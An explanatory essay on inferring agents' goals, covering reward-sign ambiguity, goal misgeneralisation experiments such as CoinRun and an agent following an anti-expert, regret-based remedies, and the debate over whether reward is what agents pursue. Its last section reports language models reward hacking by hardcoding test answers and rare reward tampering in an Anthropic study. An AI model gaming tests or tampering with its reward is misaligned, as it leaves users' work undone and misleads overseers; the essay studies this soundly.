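Explanations of nearly the same length can still get very different weights under a simplicity prior, which typically halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. A difference of ten bits would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But the difference depends on the programming language. In most languages "maximise, food = −1" is no longer than "minimise, food = +1", and a language that made one of them shorter would only reflect its designer's expectations. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some contrived languages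 would give the right answer, and they assume a "reasonable" language without claiming to have defined one. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, since changing two signs takes almost no time.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is acting irrationally, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share some of these assumptions.

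### The symmetry in formulas

For some policies, reversing the planner amounts to changing the sign of β. Skalse and colleagues give the equations for a soft-optimal policy, the kind that MEG uses as its model of an agent:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(β × Q_β(s, a))

Q_β(s, a) = expected value of [R + (γ/β) × log of the sum over b of exp(β × Q_β(s′, b))]

Here s′ is the next state and b runs over the actions available there. Skalse and colleagues consider only positive β, but the equations also work when β is negative. If R and β both change sign, −Q_β solves the new equations. The product β × Q_β stays the same, so the logarithm doesn't change. The reward and the factor γ/β do change sign, so the right-hand side becomes −Q_β, matching the left. The policy depends only on the product of β and the values, so it doesn't change either. We therefore can't distinguish (β, U) from (−β, −U), where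 U is the total reward, by observing the agent's choices.

For the same reason, MEG is the same for a utility function and its negation, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. The signed version gives them opposite scores, so a mouse that scores −0.19 for getting cheese scores +0.19 for missing it. The observer still has to decide which utility function belongs to the mouse.

The symmetry can fail for a Boltzmann policy over Q*. Q* is the expected return when all later choices are optimal, and negating the reward changes which choices are optimal, so it does not simply flip the sign of Q*. In the A/B example, Q* for A is 5 with the original rewards and 10, not −5, with the negated ones.

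Two walkers on the line illustrate how this affects behaviour. One has a reward of +1 at the food and the negative β from before, about −0.43. The other has a reward of −1 at the food and a β of +0.43.

| Places from the food | Chance of stepping away: food +1, β = −0.43 | Chance of stepping away: food −1, β = +0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

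The walkers behave alike right beside the food but differently when they are two or more places away. If food is worth −1, a walker two places away loses nothing by stepping towards it, because an optimal agent would turn back before reaching it. Both actions therefore have a value of 0, and the walker chooses between them with equal probability. For the walker with the negative β, every step towards the food raises the value of its position, so it still avoids stepping that way.

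An observer who knows that both candidates are Boltzmann policies over Q* could therefore distinguish them. But this rules out only the exact negation of the food reward. Suppose instead that the only reward is a penalty of γ^d for stepping towards the food from d places away. With a β of +0.43, an agent with this reward reproduces the middle column exactly. Its goal is also to keep away from the food, though in a more elaborate way.

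### The anti-rational limit

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) place avoidance on the same scale as ordinary error. They model a person's choices with the Boltzmann rule, applied to the rewards of the options. They derive the rule by assuming that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε and that the choices are otherwise as random as possible. A perfectly rational person has an ε of 0 and an infinite β, the rule's rationality parameter. The largest possible ε is the best reward minus the worst (the paper prints the two in the wrong order), and a person with that ε always picks the worst option. Jeon and colleagues call this limit, where β goes to minus infinity, anti-rational.

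Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 5. Random choice averages 2, which is 3 short of the best. A person who averages 1 is 4 short, and the formula gives a β of about −0.28. At that β, the person chooses the three options with probabilities of 50%, 38% and 12%.

In the main version of this model, a person chooses a whole course of action at once, so (β, r) and (−β, −r) fit the person's behaviour equally well. An anti-rational person with reward r acts exactly as a perfectly rational person with reward −r would. Jeon and colleagues also mention a version that applies Q* to single actions, in which the two can act differently, as they do on the line.

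### Assuming the agent is better than chance

The usual way to settle the sign is to assume that β is positive. This assumption is simple and usually right for people doing familiar tasks, but when it is wrong, more data makes the error worse. Suppose a mouse wants cheese, worth 1 to it, but a fault makes it move away in 60 of 100 trials. The observer assumes that β is 1 and considers only whether cheese is worth +1 or −1. Each move away multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by e, and each move towards the cheese divides them by e. After 100 trials, the odds are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1, in favour of the wrong answer.

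Ghosal and colleagues show more generally that overestimating β makes an observer overconfident, and they recommend choosing a lower value when uncertain. If the observer in this example assumed a β of 0.1, the odds would still favour the wrong answer, but only by about 7 to 1. If the observer gave positive and negative values of β equal weight, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 regardless of the number of trials.

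Ghosal and colleagues also fit β from data. They give a person a known reward, record the person's choices and find the β that best explains them, then use this β to infer unknown rewards. In a study with seven people, this improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. The same procedure could in principle reveal a negative β. However, it requires the person to adopt the known reward, and Ghosal and colleagues admit that they assume one can "incept" it into a person's head. A program whose reward is a line of code doesn't require this assumption, because the designer can replace that line.

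Fitting β also has limits when the avoidance comes from mistaken beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues simulated agents that exaggerated the probability of good or bad outcomes. Fitting β gave no clear improvement for these agents. When the optimism or pessimism was very strong, no candidate reward explained the behaviour well, so the true one didn't stand out.

### Assuming the agent improves

A weaker assumption is that the agent may perform badly at first but improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer, such as a recommendation system, watching someone who is still learning, such as a user finding out which films they like. The observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards.

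In one model, the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by assuming that the learner's most recent action in each state is the best one there. If the state never changes and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this guess is at most the learner's own total loss plus 1. But the observer learns little else, because a learner may always take the same action whether that action is better than all the others or only as good as them.

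The other model assumes that the learner settles into a Boltzmann policy with a known, positive β. The observer can then use the learner's mistakes to infer the reward of each action, up to an added constant. If the learner chooses to stay away 80% of the time and β is 1, staying away is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, more than approaching. If β is actually −1, staying away is worth about 1.4 less. The inferred difference in reward is the log-odds divided by β, so an error in the sign of β reverses the sign of the difference.

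An observer who assumes that an agent is improving can attribute early avoidance to the agent not yet having found out that food is good. The assumption can't explain avoidance that persists, and it is most likely to fail in those cases. The agent in the hot stove example gives up on an option with an average payoff of 1.6 and takes 0 from then on. Its loss per choice never shrinks, so it isn't the kind of learner that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe. An observer who assumes it is will conclude that the agent prefers 0. An agent whose returns get steadily worse under one reward also gets steadily better under the negated reward, so a consistent change in behaviour doesn't show which direction is improvement.

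### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate what the internal workings can add. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand those two goals are exact opposites.

Two different algorithms could lead Alice to make the same call. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which looks like the behaviour of someone who wants the money. In the other, she estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which looks like the behaviour of someone who wants Bob to win and has taken his confidence at face value.

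This reading depends on whether the variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of symbol grounding, and it is much harder to solve for a brain than for a labelled program. They add that in practice one could watch how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's hand, although interpreting her play would again rely on normative assumptions.

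Inspection is most useful for finding mistakes. It could show that a walker has recorded the wrong location for the food, or that a random-number generator overrides its choices. It is less useful when the behaviour is an exact reversal of goal-seeking. Suppose a program stores a number for each place, raises it after every meal there and always moves to the neighbouring place with the lower number. An engineer could say that the program minimises value, or that the numbers are penalties and the program minimises them in the ordinary way, and both descriptions would fit all of the code.

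### Experiments that separate the explanations

An observer usually has more specific explanations in mind than "some planner and some reward", and experiments can distinguish many of them. For example, three agents might avoid food for different reasons. The first has accurate values, but its exploration rule makes it step away, like the 60/40 walker. The second tries to get food but has learned too low a value for the food or the route to it. The third competently pursues the opposite goal, in which food has a reward of −1.

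Switching off exploration shows whether the exploration rule is causing the avoidance. With ζ at 0, the 60/40 walker goes straight to the food, while the other two agents keep away. For a Boltzmann policy with a negative β, the experimenter has to replace the rule with a greedy one, since setting β to 0 only makes the agent move at random. Always taking the agent's most probable action would instead make the 60/40 walker step away from the food every time, so a harmless setting would look like a strong aversion. The test can't be used on networks that output action probabilities directly and have no separate exploration rule.

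Moving the food helps distinguish learned avoidance from an opposite goal, provided that the agent keeps learning. An agent that avoids a place because of bad experiences there has had none at the new place. If it finds the food there and nothing bad happens, it should start to return, whereas an agent with the opposite goal should start to avoid the new place. The result is less clear if the agent has learned to avoid the sight of the food, because it will then avoid the food in its new position too. In that case, the experimenter can make the agent visit the food repeatedly under safe conditions. After 100 forced tries of the risky option in the hot stove example, the agent's average payoff from that option has a better than 99% chance of being positive, and a greedy agent would then keep choosing the option. An agent with the opposite goal would have no reason to change its behaviour after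 forced visits.

Increasing the prize also distinguishes these two agents. On the bridge, with a 5% chance of slipping at each step, SARSA's value for setting out is −10.4 when the prize is 10. That value becomes positive once the prize exceeds about 23, so an agent that has learned about the larger prize will start to cross. For an agent with the opposite goal, a larger prize is a larger penalty. The effect of a larger reward also depends on the exploration rule. If food becomes ten times as valuable, the 60/40 walker behaves the same, but a walker with a β of −0.43 that is beside the food steps away 98% of the time, up from 60%.

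| Change | Exploration rule with accurate values | Learned avoidance | Opposite goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration off | Goes to the food | Keeps away | Keeps away |
| Food in a new place | Avoids the new place once its values are updated | Approaches after safe meals there | Avoids the new place after finding food there |
| Repeated safe visits | No change | Approaches | No change |
| Food worth much more | No change (ζ-greedy) or stronger avoidance (negative β) | Approaches if the gain outweighs the expected loss | Same or stronger avoidance |

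These tests are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because each explanation already includes an assumption about the planner. Without that assumption, some pairs of explanations can't be separated. A return minimiser that values food and a maximiser that dislikes it get the same result on every test, as do soft-optimal agents with both signs reversed. Learned avoidance and an opposite goal can also be indistinguishable once training has ended. A greedy agent that wrongly values food at −1 and can no longer learn will make the same choices as one for which food really is worth −1, however many safe meals it has.

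Adding a second reward narrows the question but doesn't show whether the agent is a maximiser or a minimiser. Suppose an agent seeks water and avoids food. It may be a maximiser that likes water and dislikes food, or a minimiser that likes food and dislikes water. Assuming that it likes water is enough to conclude that it dislikes food. The earlier conclusion that Hershberger's chicks still wanted food depends on a similar assumption. The chicks ran to a stationary cup and ate, but a chick that disliked food and reliably brought about what it disliked would do the same. People reject that explanation because they already assume that hungry chicks want to eat.

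## Agents that lose reward by pursuing a learned goal

Training can give an agent a goal that has little to do with food. Such an agent loses reward by heading somewhere else, whereas an agent with the opposite goal avoids food because it is food. Suppose a designer trains a walker on lines where the food always lies at the right-hand end. Going to the food and going right earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours one over the other. If the designer later puts the food at place 90 and the walker at place 100, a walker that has learned to go right will walk away from the food. Like an indifferent walker's steps, its steps are goal-averse when it is to the right of the food and goal-directed when it is to the left.

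When an agent loses reward by pursuing a learned goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define it as earning little reward in a situation unlike training while still behaving in a way that looks like the pursuit of some goal. To check for goal pursuit, they use the method from *Agents and Devices* for distinguishing agents from devices. In a small grid, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that headed for the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when it started elsewhere.

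*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning a little retuning would make it do the task well. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally. In both, the reward can be entirely correct, unlike the negated rewards that sometimes produced good behaviour.

### A coin at the end of the level

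CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

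The agent still collects many coins because they often lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that always moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, the agent's rewards hardly changed.

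This agent ignores the reward. If it were avoiding the coin, it would steer round it and collect fewer coins than the program that always goes right. Its results probably don't make it goal-averse either, because it should collect more coins than an agent that pressed buttons at random, which would rarely get far enough to reach one. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

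The agent had an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated the value of its situation. In 950 images from the game, the critic gave the highest values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But the actor had learned a different goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Predicting the agent's path from the critic's values would therefore have given the wrong result.

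### Keys that open nothing

The second task is a maze with keys and chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was an excellent strategy. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally tried to reach the key icons that the game displays in a corner to show what the player is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying while chests remained unopened.

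Here the agent loses reward as a side effect of taking detours for keys it can't use. It still opens chests along the way rather than avoiding them. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of a later chest by about 10%. If time runs out before the agent reaches the chest, it loses that reward altogether.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar side effect by changing only the length of an episode. Their agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields stayed useful. In tests of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters, which left it in an unfamiliar situation, and it went on collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had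 seen mazes without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

### Following the wrong guide

A learned goal can also make an agent do worse than chance. DeepMind researchers trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and it sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and carry on alone, though it received no direct reward for following. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, lists memory, the expert's disappearances and a bias in the agent's attention towards the expert among the necessary ingredients.

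Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept receiving negative rewards. Over 100 test runs with five spheres each, it did far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the problem and looked for the right order itself.

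This agent follows the bot and ignores the reward. Its results clearly qualify it as goal-averse, but it doesn't avoid reward, because the same policy earns a high reward when the bot is an expert. An agent that avoided reward would leave the expert too.

The observed reward probably had no effect because following the bot had almost never led to a negative reward in training. The agent's network was fixed during the test, so a negative reward was just another input, and the agent had had little chance to learn that a series of negative rewards means the bot is wrong.

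Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, say that they didn't design this failure, whereas researchers built most of the other examples on purpose. To compare it with ordinary incompetence, they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, which lost it much less reward than visiting the wrong spheres. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, improving its understanding of the world can make the outcome worse. In this case, an agent that followed faster and more accurately would be penalised sooner.

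### A preference with the wrong sign

The closest thing to an opposite goal in this research is a small example without a neural network. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a woman called Alice. She dislikes stops most of all, and she also dislikes high prices and night flights:

Alice's score = −price − 5 × stops − 3 (if at night)

The assistant searches for any weights that explain her bookings, and happens to find these:

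assistant's score = price − 5 × stops + 2 (if at night)

The first three rows of the table show one of Alice's past choices, and the last two show a made-up choice she might face later.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past: non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past: one stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past: one stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
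| New: non-stop, night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas pick the non-stop flight in the past choice and agree on the other booking the assistant learned from. These bookings show that Alice avoids stops, but not whether she likes or dislikes high prices. In the new choice, the assistant picks the flight she would like least. It pursues the opposite of what she wants on price and night flying.

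But this assistant is a formula with three labelled numbers. None of these experiments shows a trained neural network that represents reward as something to avoid. To show that, researchers would need an agent that correctly locates the coin wherever it lies and then steers around it. They would also have to rule out learned avoidance with tests such as repeated safe visits.

### Why one goal wins over another

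When several goals fit the training equally well, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour those that are easier to learn or that offer more frequent successes. Collecting keys fits this description, because the agent must pick up a key before it can open any chest. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

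Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse, that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some with one object and others with two in succession, then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Crosses had the strongest influence. Both studies used networks of a kind common in image recognition, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature matters more.

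The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that they had never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating. For about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

Goals from the first stage of training also survived the second. To explain this, Brown and Young treat the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. In a simplified version with two features that learn equally fast,

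change in each feature's value = (target − object's current value) / 2

Suppose the target is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object already has a value of 2 from "cross", so "black" and "cross" gain only 1 each.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
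|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The agent in the last row would choose a red cross over a black one about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only black crosses. It is pursuing a goal it learned earlier, but someone who knew only about the most recent stage would see it turn down reward more often than chance.

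In the full model, features are learned at different speeds and influence one another. The model uses 57 fitted numbers to describe 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters less overall than the example suggests. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network.

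In the reported experiments, training on one feature sometimes lowered the value of another. A low score may only mean that the agent prefers other objects, so this is not evidence of avoidance.

### Remedies

One remedy is to train the agent in situations where the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues placed it at random within the last fifth of every level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

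Other tasks need more varied training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The paper's version of keys and chests also needed about 10% of training mazes to break the usual pattern, while a task in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed about 1%.

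They explain why a few training mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not stop a mouse from learning to go to the corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can leave it with that goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in every later maze, the same mouse may get a return of 0.

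Their remedy is to choose training mazes by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible return in this maze − agent's return in this maze

A mouse that ignores the cheese has little or no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but up to 1 when it is elsewhere. A second program therefore looks for mazes with high regret and gives the agent more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of these mazes. In their experiments, every version of the method they tested worked in the corner task when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The best version worked in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

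That best version had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the best possible return exactly. A practical program has to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in the same maze. In keys and chests, an agent that mostly collects keys seldom gets a high return by luck, so the estimated regret stays low in the mazes that could correct its behaviour. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The approach also requires a correct reward and training mazes where the goals lead to different behaviour, or a way of creating such mazes.

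Another option is for the agent to keep several possible goals and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent images from 50 new levels without any rewards. Their algorithm produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person chose between two pictures that illustrated them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone. These are a company's results for its own proprietary algorithm. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent that defers to people whenever its candidate goals conflict may be too cautious to be useful.

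For agents that plan by proposing intermediate targets, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests adding an estimator that can reject unsuitable targets.

### Is reward what the agent pursues?

In all the reinforcement learning experiments above, agents trained on the right reward learned to pursue something else. These results are relevant to a wider dispute about what reward does.

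Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment can require many abilities. A McGill University lecture on the paper gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. It would have to recognise dirt, remember where things belong and anticipate what people will do next, but nobody would need to specify a separate objective for each ability. A defender of this view could add that CoinRun is too limited an environment, and that an agent that kept learning in a varied world would soon learn that going right doesn't always earn reward.

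An experiment by Shah and colleagues gives this defence mixed support. Their agent, which kept learning throughout, got a reward for chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and spent a long time earning almost nothing. Eventually it learned to leave some standing. But when the researchers made regrowth impossible after the last tree was gone, the agent never recovered.

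TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. This objection has some force, because any behaviour fits some reward function. One can describe the CoinRun agent as maximising a reward for going right, but that isn't the reward it received. Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation doesn't explain knowledge, perception, language or imitation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to reducing everything to a single number, which hides conflicts between different aims.

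In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is best thought of as something that changes an agent, and that the agent need not come to value it. In the policy-gradient method, for example, reward only scales each update, which strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The agent doesn't have to perceive the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, grab it and carry it to the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because it has never been rewarded for trying to get the button pressed. It may have a reason not to, since pressing the button would change its goals and leave the rubbish where it is.

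Turner also answers the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects agents that get a lot of reward. Training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will do just as well as one that seeks reward. Proofs that learning converges on the best policy don't show that training must produce reward-seekers either, because they rely on the agent trying everything often enough, including actions that would destroy it.

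*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner, raises the main published objection to the scope of his claim. It reports gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward in a straightforward sense. Turner limits his essay to methods that adjust a policy without such planning, and accepts that AIXI would maximise reward. He also concedes in a footnote that most people would probably choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

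Silver and colleagues' claim about which abilities reward-driven training produces is compatible with Turner's claim about what the resulting agents pursue. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between a measure of success, which shapes an agent during training, and a target state, which the agent tries to bring about. For the CoinRun agent, the coin was the measure of success and the end of the level was the target state.

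The misgeneralisation experiments support Turner's narrower claim. The anti-expert case is the strongest evidence, because the agent could observe its reward and still did nothing to increase it. But the agent had learned in a narrow environment where it could do well by following the expert, so its behaviour is weak evidence about systems that already know what a reward is.

### Models that seek the score

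Large language models have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. In a later reply on TurnTrout, Turner says he overlooked this in 2022, when he argued that an agent couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He now withdraws that argument and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly because models may have picked up the stereotype of an AI that always wants more reward.

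Turner still doubts that language models have become true reward optimisers. They often "reward hack", for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of solving the problem, and he names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model that did this often. He calls this specification gaming, meaning that the model meets the stated requirements in an unintended way. A true reward optimiser would pursue the reward signal itself, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. He cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually led Claude towards an opportunity to do that, and it took the opportunity in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

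This is good evidence that tampering was rare, but weaker evidence that models don't care about their scores. A model might seek a high score in every way except tampering, and Turner himself says there is no experimental data on this possibility. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

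Turner's definition of a reward optimiser is also hard to apply. In 2022 he described it as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its program seems to make this choice, unless its task was only to pass the tests. He has recently made a prediction with stricter conditions. He expects no published result to show a model that makes this choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, does so because of ordinary reinforcement learning, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The last condition would exclude a model that sought its score only by cheating on tests.

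*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, like the failure in CoinRun. Doing the task and getting a high score usually go together in training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did, so a model could learn to pursue either. It can be hard to tell which one a model is pursuing. For example, a model that tries to find out how a test is scored might want a high score, or it might only be trying to work out what the task requires.

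Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model a task whose score clearly doesn't depend on the result. A model that pursues the task should still do the work, while a model that pursues the score should switch to whatever does affect the score. The score-pursuing model would be strongly goal-directed towards the recorded reward, even if it left the user's task undone.
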